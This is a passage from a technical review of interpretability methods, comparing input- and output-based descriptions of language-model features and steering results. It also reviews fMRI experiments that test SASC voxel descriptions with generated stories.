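where v is the feature's direction and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The largest numbers in w belong to the tokens that the feature should promote, and the smallest to those it should suppress. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens at each end and writes a description. The calculation needs no text at all, but it ignores anything that the layers in between do to the feature's output.

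The second method, *TokenChange*, measures the effect directly. It runs 32 short passages through the model, first normally and then with the feature fixed at a high value, and averages the change in each token's score. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the tokens whose scores changed most.

For all the features in the feed-forward layers of Gemma-2 2B, the researchers estimate that VocabProj takes about 140 times less computation than collecting top-activating text from a fairly small corpus, and TokenChange about 390 times less.

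### Testing both sides of a description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. This is close to checking whether SASC's explanation score is above zero, so a description can pass even if it is much too broad.

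For the output test, the researchers generate 12 short texts by amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two randomly chosen features. Another language model reads the description and the three sets of texts, then picks the set that matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The *residual stream* is the running vector that each layer adds its result to.

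| Source of the description | Gemma-2, residual stream features | Gemma-2, feed-forward features | Llama-3.1, residual stream features | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
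| One description from all three sources | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Descriptions from top-activating text score higher on the input test in all four columns. Output-based descriptions score higher on the output test in three columns, but for Llama's residual stream features, VocabProj does worse than top-activating text and TokenChange only equals it. Part of TokenChange's advantage also comes from its similarity to the test, since both fix the feature at unusual values.

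Combining the sources helps most with Gemma's residual stream features. A single description based on all three sources passes the input test 10 percentage points more often than one based on top-activating text alone, and the output test 16 points more often. For Llama's neurons, the combined description does barely better on the input test and no better than VocabProj alone on the output test.

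For these neurons, descriptions from top-activating text pass the output test only 36.9 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Describing the input better raises this rate only slightly. The descriptions that Choi and colleagues selected from many candidates by simulation score pass the input test 89.8 per cent of the time, but the output test only 39 per cent. Since even VocabProj reaches only 45.8 per cent, many of the neurons may not affect the output in a way that a short phrase can describe.

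The input scores are not comparable between columns. A neuron that activates at least slightly on almost every sentence passes about half the time with any description. A sparse feature that is inactive on all ten sentences fails automatically because the two averages are equal. The neurons' high scores therefore don't show that neurons are easier to describe than the features.

### How often the two sides agree

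Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma features, one from top-activating text and one from VocabProj. The two were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the one from top-activating text, and for another 23 per cent the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13 per cent, the two had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that passed both tests, so agreement among all descriptions is probably lower.

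The companion blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature whose two descriptions fit together. The feature activates most on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". It seems to help the model write phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". A helper model that saw only the feature's top-activating text would probably describe it as "public events".

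Output-based methods can also describe *dead* features, which never activate on the corpus and so have no top-activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions and token lists to write prompts for a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the sampled residual stream features and 9 per cent of the feed-forward ones. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so it isn't clear that these features do anything in ordinary text.

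VocabProj and TokenChange can describe a feature only with tokens from the model's vocabulary. A feature that tracks position in a document has no natural set of tokens, so these methods are likely to miss it, as SASC does.

### What a feature's weights reveal

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe features from their weights alone. One set of a feature's weights determines when it activates, and comparing this set with the model's vector for each input token shows which tokens should activate the feature. Another set determines what the feature adds to the model's vector when it activates, and comparing that set with the output matrix, as VocabProj does, shows which tokens the feature should promote.

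A feature counts as *semantic* if its highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group. This requires the top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores to be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". On the output side, an average of 24.01 per cent of features pass in Gemma-2 2B and 25.62 per cent in Gemma-2 9B.

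These percentages depend heavily on where Liu and Deng set the thresholds. They set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion by design. The share passing all three would be an eighth if the criteria were independent and half if they were identical. So the percentages don't show that three-quarters of features are meaningless. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it hardly changed on the output side when they moved the thresholds.

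In Llama-3.1 8B, many features in the first layers have a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Almost no features at the start have a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer do. Top-activating text may therefore be a better guide to what early features do than to what late ones do.

Liu and Deng tested how semantic features affect the output by setting them to zero on the prompts that activated them most. They compared each with a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had a larger effect on the score of its top token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This test is easier to pass than an interchange intervention, because it checks the score of one token already identified from the weights and doesn't require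 the model's answer to change.

Other features mainly affect *attention*, the mechanism by which a model moves information from one token to another. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly influence which tokens the next layer takes information from. Removing one of these features changed the relevant attention more than removing a matched feature did, with a median ratio of at least 9 in every comparison. Such a feature may have no recognisable group of input or output tokens. A helper model could still find a theme in its top-activating text, but the theme wouldn't explain what the feature does.

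### Steering and editing

Someone who only wants to detect a concept in text doesn't need to know whether the model uses the unit that responds to it. For example, the classifiers that Singh and colleagues built from BERT's factors needed only activations that varied with the topic or emotion.

The difference between what activates a unit and what the unit promotes matters a great deal for *steering*, which means changing a unit's activation to make the model write about something or behave in a certain way. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two features of a Gemma-2 model. One, at layer 8, activates strongly on "primary", and its own weights point to the same word. Amplifying it moderately has no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, promotes "hair",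 and at a suitable strength it makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. None of the tokens that activate this feature most are among those it promotes, so someone searching for "hair" in descriptions of top-activating text might not find it.

They therefore give each feature an *output score*, which measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the tokens its weights suggest it promotes. Features rarely have both a high output score and top-activating tokens that match the tokens they promote. Discarding features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The table shows the results for two layers of Gemma-2 9B.

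| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In Arad and colleagues' own results, the filter multiplied the unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, less than the two- to threefold improvement they report. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well as steering with the best features.

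Later work also finds that activations alone are a poor guide to choosing features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) started with features that were active more often on prompts for a task than on neutral ones, and removed those with almost no effect on the output. Even so, between 2.7 and 46 per cent of the features in each condition did not respond at any strength tested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that steering can work on some inputs and fail or have unintended effects on others, so a few successful examples do not establish what a feature does.

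Editing a model's weights requires even more care. If GPT-2 XL spreads a concept over many neurons, changing the one with the best description will leave most of the information in place. In the interchange tests, a fifth of the first layer accounted for most of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. On most of those tasks, using GPT-4's descriptions to decide which of them to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

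## Brain-scanning experiments with text written from the descriptions

Researchers can test a voxel's description by writing new text from it, showing the text to the person in the scanner and measuring the voxel's response. This is a harder test than SASC's own score, which uses only the fitted encoding model and no new brain data. Researchers can't replace a voxel's activity in a living person with a value from another prompt, as they can with a neuron's activation in GPT-2 XL.

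Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* presents a test of this kind, called *generative causal testing* (GCT). The team first posted its results in 2024 and has since revised them, and the journal *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper. Most of SASC's authors belong to the team, so GCT is not an independent check of their earlier work. It has five steps:

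1. Three people listen to about 20 hours of stories in a scanner.
2. The researchers fit an encoding model for each voxel.
3. SASC describes what the encoding model responds to.
4. A language model writes new stories from the descriptions.
5. The same three people read the new stories in the scanner.

A description can fail this test because it doesn't fit the encoding model, because the encoding model doesn't match the brain, or because the new text doesn't fit the description.

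### From the recordings to an encoding model

LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, published recordings of people listening to stories. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) doesn't measure the activity of brain cells directly. It tracks blood oxygen, which rises after the cells become active and peaks about six seconds later. An encoding model therefore has to use words from several seconds earlier. For the voxels that SASC describes, the predicted response at time t, in seconds, is

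w₁·h(t − 2) + w₂·h(t − 4) + w₃·h(t − 6) + w₄·h(t − 8)

where h is the list of numbers that a middle layer of LLaMA, a language model, produces for the words at that moment. The weights w₁ to w₄ are different for every voxel. The researchers fitted them to about 33,000 images per person.

The encoding models were tested on three further stories, which each person heard five or ten times. Averaging the repeated responses removes some of the noise. The correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.13 over the whole brain, compared with 0.03 for a model given only the word rate.

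### What SASC's score shows about a voxel

Singh and colleagues applied SASC to 500 voxels per person, chosen from roughly 90,000 because their encoding models predicted well and differed from one another. The descriptions of these 1,500 voxels had an average explanation score of 1.27 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for BERT's factors. Part of each average comes from reporting the best of five candidate descriptions.

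This score covers only the first of the three links, from the description to the encoding model. Across the 1,500 voxels, its correlation with the encoding model's prediction error, which concerns the second link, from the model to the brain, was 0.01. A phrase can therefore describe an encoding model well even if the model predicts the brain's responses poorly.

Some descriptions agree with what neuroscientists already knew about the voxel's region. One voxel in a face-responsive part of the frontal cortex has the description "looking or staring in some way", based on n-grams such as "eyed her suspiciously" and "locks eyes with". Another has the description "laughter or amusement" and is in the auditory cortex, where earlier recordings had found responses to the sound of laughter. These matches are encouraging because SASC receives no information about a voxel's location. But Singh and colleagues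 chose the examples, and other voxels in a face-responsive region have descriptions with no obvious connection to faces, including "food preparation".

They also roughly checked the descriptions against the recordings. For each moment in the three test stories, they measured how close the recent words were in meaning to the voxel's description, using the same embedding model as in the 54 artificial modules. The rank correlation between this closeness and the measured response averaged 0.033, about a tenth of the 0.35 the encoding models achieved on these voxels.

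Singh and colleagues point out that 0.033 is more than 15 times its standard error. That overstates the certainty if the standard error treats the voxels as independent, since every voxel was tested on the same three stories. A correct description is also likely to get a low value if its subject is rare. If nobody cooks in the three stories, for example, they can't show whether a voxel responds to cooking. Stories written from the descriptions avoid this problem.

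### Writing a story for 17 voxels

For GCT, the researchers again described 500 voxels per person, this time with GPT-4 as the helper model and n-grams of one to three words. They kept the 40 voxels per person with the highest *stability score*, a measure of how closely two encoding models agree about a voxel. They then picked 17 of these by hand to get a variety of descriptions.

GPT-4 then wrote 17-paragraph stories, with one paragraph for each voxel. Each new paragraph had to continue the story, match the next voxel's description, and include some of that voxel's key n-grams. The researchers generated eight stories per person and kept the best ones. Participants read them on a screen at about the speed of conversation.

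The measure of success for voxel v is

d = (mean response to v's own paragraph) − (mean response to the other 16 paragraphs)

in standard deviations of the voxel's response. The control text is therefore part of the same story, in the same style, and on 16 other subjects. This is a better control than SASC's phrases "not similar" to the description, which can push the response unusually low.

The three participants did not contribute equally good data.

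| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of the encoding models, whole brain | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Average head movement during the new stories (mm) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Stories kept | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The most detailed results come from participant 2, who was also the pilot participant.

### Results for single voxels

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. About half would have done so by chance if the descriptions were worthless. The average difference was 0.198 standard deviations, which is clear across the whole set of voxels but small for any one of them. If responses follow a normal distribution, a single brain image taken during a voxel's own paragraph would show a higher response than one taken during another paragraph only about 56 per cent of the time.

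Noise in the scanner limits how large the difference could be. For the 17 voxels of participant 2, the estimated reliability of a single hearing of a story averages only 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical responses every time. The researchers estimated a ceiling for these voxels as

ceiling = (r / √s) × d(c)

where r is the correlation between predicted and measured responses during the new stories, s is the voxel's reliability, and d(c) is the difference that the encoding model predicts after the researchers cut off any predictions beyond ±c. The cut-off is necessary because some predictions exceed 10 standard deviations, which no real voxel reaches.

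The average ceiling is 0.53 with a cut-off of two standard deviations, 0.71 with three and 0.83 with four. The measured average for these voxels was 0.26, roughly a third to a half of the ceiling, depending on the cut-off. The table shows ten of the 17 voxels, with ceilings for the cut-off of three standard deviations.

| Description | Difference predicted by the encoding model | Ceiling | Measured difference |
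|---|---|---|---|
| measurements | 3.43 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| food preparation | 1.61 | 1.64 | 0.60 |
| communication | 1.33 | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| locations | 1.90 | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| birthdays | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| time | 2.25 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| death | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| hair and clothing | 1.30 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| emotion | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| surprise | 1.38 | 0.60 | −0.14 |

The ceiling is only a rough guide for individual voxels. "Birthdays" and "death" both exceed their ceilings. For "food preparation", r / √s is 1.17, although it is meant to estimate a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. The ceiling also depends on the encoding model, so a better model could raise it.

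The participants had listened to the original stories but read the new ones, so the descriptions seem to apply to the meaning of the words and not just their sound. When participant 2 listened to five of the new stories in a synthetic voice, the effect was slightly weaker but still significant. The researchers suspect that the artificial speech partly explains the weaker effect.

The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the description, because the story prompts also contained n-grams chosen for each voxel. These n-grams had their own effect: responses rose significantly after they appeared and peaked about six seconds later. Other voxels to which SASC had given the same description responded to the paragraph by 0.14 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.19 for the voxels it was written for. Most of the effect therefore extends to voxels whose own n-grams weren't in the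 prompts, although their n-grams may have been similar to those that were.

### Known regions of the brain

The researchers also applied GCT to whole regions by averaging the encoding models of all the voxels in each. They tested eight regions that neuroscientists had previously identified, and all eight responded more to the paragraphs written from their own descriptions. Several descriptions match the region's known role. For example, the extrastriate body area responds to pictures of bodies, and its description is "body parts".

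The description of the occipital face area doesn't match as well. The region responds to pictures of faces, but SASC described it as "personal growth and reflection". Text on this subject did raise the region's response, but the phrase seems unlikely to capture what the region does. Text about personal growth is also about people, and the paragraph may have worked because of that or something else such text tends to contain.

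Three of the regions respond to places, and paragraphs written for any one of them activated all three. To find what distinguishes each region from the other two, the researchers had SASC describe the difference between that region's predicted response and the responses of its neighbours. The table shows the descriptions for participant 2.

| Region | Description of the region | Description of what distinguishes it |
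|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial cortex | travel and location names | location names |
| Parahippocampal place area | scenes and settings | unappetizing foods |
| Occipital place area | direction and location descriptions | spatial positioning and directions |

In participant 2, the new paragraphs separated the first two regions from their neighbours, but the paragraph for the occipital place area still activated all three regions. In participant 3, all three paragraphs separated their regions from the neighbours. Microsoft Research states that GCT "teased the three apart", but of these two participants, that is true only of participant 3.

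"Unappetizing foods" is a successful description in this test because the parahippocampal place area responds more to text about such foods than two similar regions do. It would be misleading as a summary of what the area responds to, because all three regions may respond far more strongly to places.

The researchers tried the same thing with five regions of the *language network*, a group of areas that respond to language of all kinds. They found no text that activated one region while suppressing the average of the others. This supports the claim that the regions do the same job, but less strongly than the researchers say, because SASC mostly finds differences in subject matter. If one region handled word order and another handled word meaning, SASC would probably miss the difference.

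### New regions in the prefrontal cortex

The researchers also used GCT to look for regions that nobody had described before. They divided the prefrontal cortex of participants 2 and 3 into a grid of small candidate regions and kept those with high stability scores. They then generated descriptions and stories for these regions and tested them in the scanner.

In participant 2, 47 of 73 candidates (64 per cent) responded significantly more to their own text. In participant 3, only 21 of 128 (16 per cent) did. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, so only about 5 per cent of these positive results should be false. The quality of the encoding models doesn't obviously explain the gap, since participant 3's models predict slightly better over the whole brain. Two people are too few to show which rate is more typical.

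Some descriptions appear in similar places in the brain in both people, which is more convincing because a false positive is unlikely to recur in the same place with the same description. These descriptions include dialogue (with words such as "said" and "told"), clock times, and measurements such as "50 feet". Showing that these regions exist in people generally would still require more participants.

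The scanner records all the voxels at once, so each story also produces a map of the whole brain's response to every description. The paragraphs about food preparation activated an area near a well-known face region. Earlier studies had found that this area responds to pictures of food. The researchers compared such maps with the weights of an older encoding model based on how often words occur together. The average correlation was 0.25 for participant 2, which is significant, and 0.09 for participant 3, which is not. Participant 3 read only two stories, so noise may account for some of the difference.

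### Finding the link that failed

When a voxel doesn't respond to the paragraph written for it, the cause could be the text, the description or the encoding model. The researchers checked each of these separately.

As a check that the text fit the descriptions, a language model judged what share of each paragraph's trigrams were relevant to each description. Paragraphs matched their own descriptions well, and the degree of match barely correlated with success in the scanner (−0.05 on average). Poorly matched text therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures.

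They then ran each paragraph through the encoding models. Most encoding models responded strongly to their own paragraph, so the descriptions generally fit the models they came from. Predicted and measured responses were positively correlated in two of the three participants, but the average correlation was only 0.19. Participant 2 had a much higher correlation of 0.67, which falls to about 0.49 without the "measurements" voxel.

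The researchers conclude by elimination that most failures happened because the encoding models didn't match the brain. For "Surprise", for example, the encoding model predicted a difference of 1.38, but the voxel responded slightly less to its own paragraph than to the others. "Hair and clothing" failed in the same way.

This doesn't account for every failure. The encoding model predicted a difference of only 0.41 for "emotion" and 0.33 for "death", so the problem arose before scanning. The "death" paragraph may have been about death without using the kinds of phrases that activate this encoding model. Some of the ten failures could also be due to noise alone, especially in participant 1, who moved more and read only two stories.

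### What the stability score measures

An encoding model can predict the test stories well and still be wrong about other text. Suppose that people in the training stories mostly cook while talking to their families. A voxel that responds to family conversation will respond during most cooking scenes, so an encoding model could attribute the response to food. The model would still predict well on test stories with the same pattern, but it would wrongly predict a response to a new story in which someone cooks alone.

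The stability score is meant to identify encoding models that are more trustworthy on new text. The researchers fitted a second encoding model to the same recordings of each voxel, using features from OPT, another language model with 30 billion parameters. They ran every distinct n-gram in the stories through both encoding models and computed

stability = correlation over all n-grams g of f_LLaMA(g) and f_OPT(g)

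where f_LLaMA and f_OPT are the two encoding models. Over the whole brain, the two kinds of encoding model predict about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer one when they disagree. If they rank the n-grams very differently, at least one of the rankings must be largely wrong, and SASC's description depends on the top of one ranking.

Voxels with higher stability scores responded more strongly to their own paragraphs in all three participants. The score requires no new scanning, so a researcher can compute it before deciding which descriptions to test. A similar comparison might help with other modules fitted to noisy data, but it has no obvious equivalent for a neuron, whose activation can be computed exactly.

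Agreement between the two encoding models doesn't prove that they are right. Both learned from the same recordings of the same stories, so if cooking and family conversation always occur together in those stories, both may make the same mistake. LLaMA and OPT also learned from broadly similar text and may represent words in similar ways.

The success rate for an ordinary voxel is probably well below 41 in 51. The 51 voxels came from the most stable 8 per cent of voxels that already had good encoding models, and even within this group, less stable voxels respond less reliably.

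### The new text has to resemble the old

The wording of the prompt affected the results as well. For participant 2, the researchers compared their usual prompt with one that asked for an interesting first-person story. The first-person stories were noticeably less effective, even though many of the original recordings were of people telling stories about themselves. The usual prompt also asked for several words related to the description, which may have mattered more than the point of view.

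The researchers also tried to activate voxels without using descriptions. In one experiment, they gave an invented checkerboard pattern of prefrontal cortex activity to a program that reconstructs language from brain recordings, then showed the resulting text to participant 2. The text was hard to follow, with sentences that barely connected, and it did not reliably produce the pattern. The encoding models also predicted the responses to this text much less accurately than the responses to the GCT stories.

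In another experiment, they steered a language model as it wrote, adjusting its internal vectors in the direction that should raise the encoding model's response. They tested this only on the encoding models, and it worked less well than asking for a paragraph that fits the description. Both experiments suggest that ordinary, coherent prose helps, because the encoding models learned from ordinary stories.

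### Voxels that respond to more than one thing

A voxel contains a very large number of brain cells, so there is little reason to expect it to respond to only one subject. The researchers looked for evidence that voxels respond to more than one, using a method from *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* that builds encoding models from yes-or-no questions. In that study, language models answered 606 questions about every run of ten words in the stories, and the encoding model predicted each voxel's response from the answers. A model with 35 of the questions reached a test correlation of 0.097, higher than that of an older model with nearly a thousand features.

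For GCT, the researchers found the single best question for each voxel and compared it with the full model. The average correlations were:

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single question | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| Full model | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.133 |

The correlation using one question is about half that of the full model. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so one question explains about a quarter as much of the variation in the response. The full model did better for 79 per cent of voxels.

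The researchers interpret this as a sign that many voxels are polysemantic. The result fits that interpretation, but a voxel with a single theme could also need several questions. It might respond to one subject that none of the questions captures well. It might also respond by degrees, more to a detailed account of cooking than to a passing mention of soup, while a yes-or-no answer treats both alike.

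A more direct test used voxels that each had two different descriptions. For participant 2, both came from SASC, which had found two distinct themes when summarizing the top n-grams. For participant 3, the two came from different encoding models. Each story covered eight voxels, with two paragraphs per voxel, one for each description. Each participant read two stories.

For most of these voxels, only one of the two descriptions worked. About 80 per cent of descriptions worked in the main experiment. If both descriptions had been that reliable, and their outcomes independent, both would have worked for about five voxels in eight. The second descriptions were therefore less reliable than those in the main experiment.

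The researchers blame SASC's heavy reliance on the n-grams with the highest responses and suggest summarising a broader range of text. A weaker second theme may hardly appear among the top n-grams, so its description could be due to chance. Alternatively, some of these voxels may have only one theme, so there was no correct second description to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how many themes each voxel has.

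In another experiment, the researchers asked for paragraphs that combined the descriptions of two voxels. These paragraphs generally raised the responses of both voxels, which shows that text written from a description can still raise a voxel's response when the text is also about something else.

### Birthdays or social gatherings

A description can pass the test in the scanner and still be too narrow. One voxel, described as "birthdays", responded more to a paragraph about birthdays than to the other 16 paragraphs, by 0.26 standard deviations. But the researchers doubt that any part of the brain is devoted to birthdays, and think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

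The stories can't answer this question, because their other paragraphs were about subjects such as measurements, directions and injury. A voxel that responds to social gatherings would respond more to a paragraph about a birthday party than to any of these. SASC's score has the same weakness when a description is too narrow. A story with paragraphs about a wedding, a dinner party and a birthday spent alone would give a much clearer answer.

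The researchers tried this kind of comparison for some descriptions that tend to occur together. For example, they asked a language model for stories that mention relationships but contain no dialogue or introspection. The brain maps differed more between descriptions than they had before, and were fairly consistent between participants. Some of the original responses to paragraphs about relationships may therefore have been responses to dialogue.

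The researchers propose repeating such comparisons in a loop, using the results of each scan to choose the descriptions to test in the next. This resembles how agents revise descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, but a language model can process thousands of test sentences in minutes, while testing each new story on a voxel requires scanning a person.
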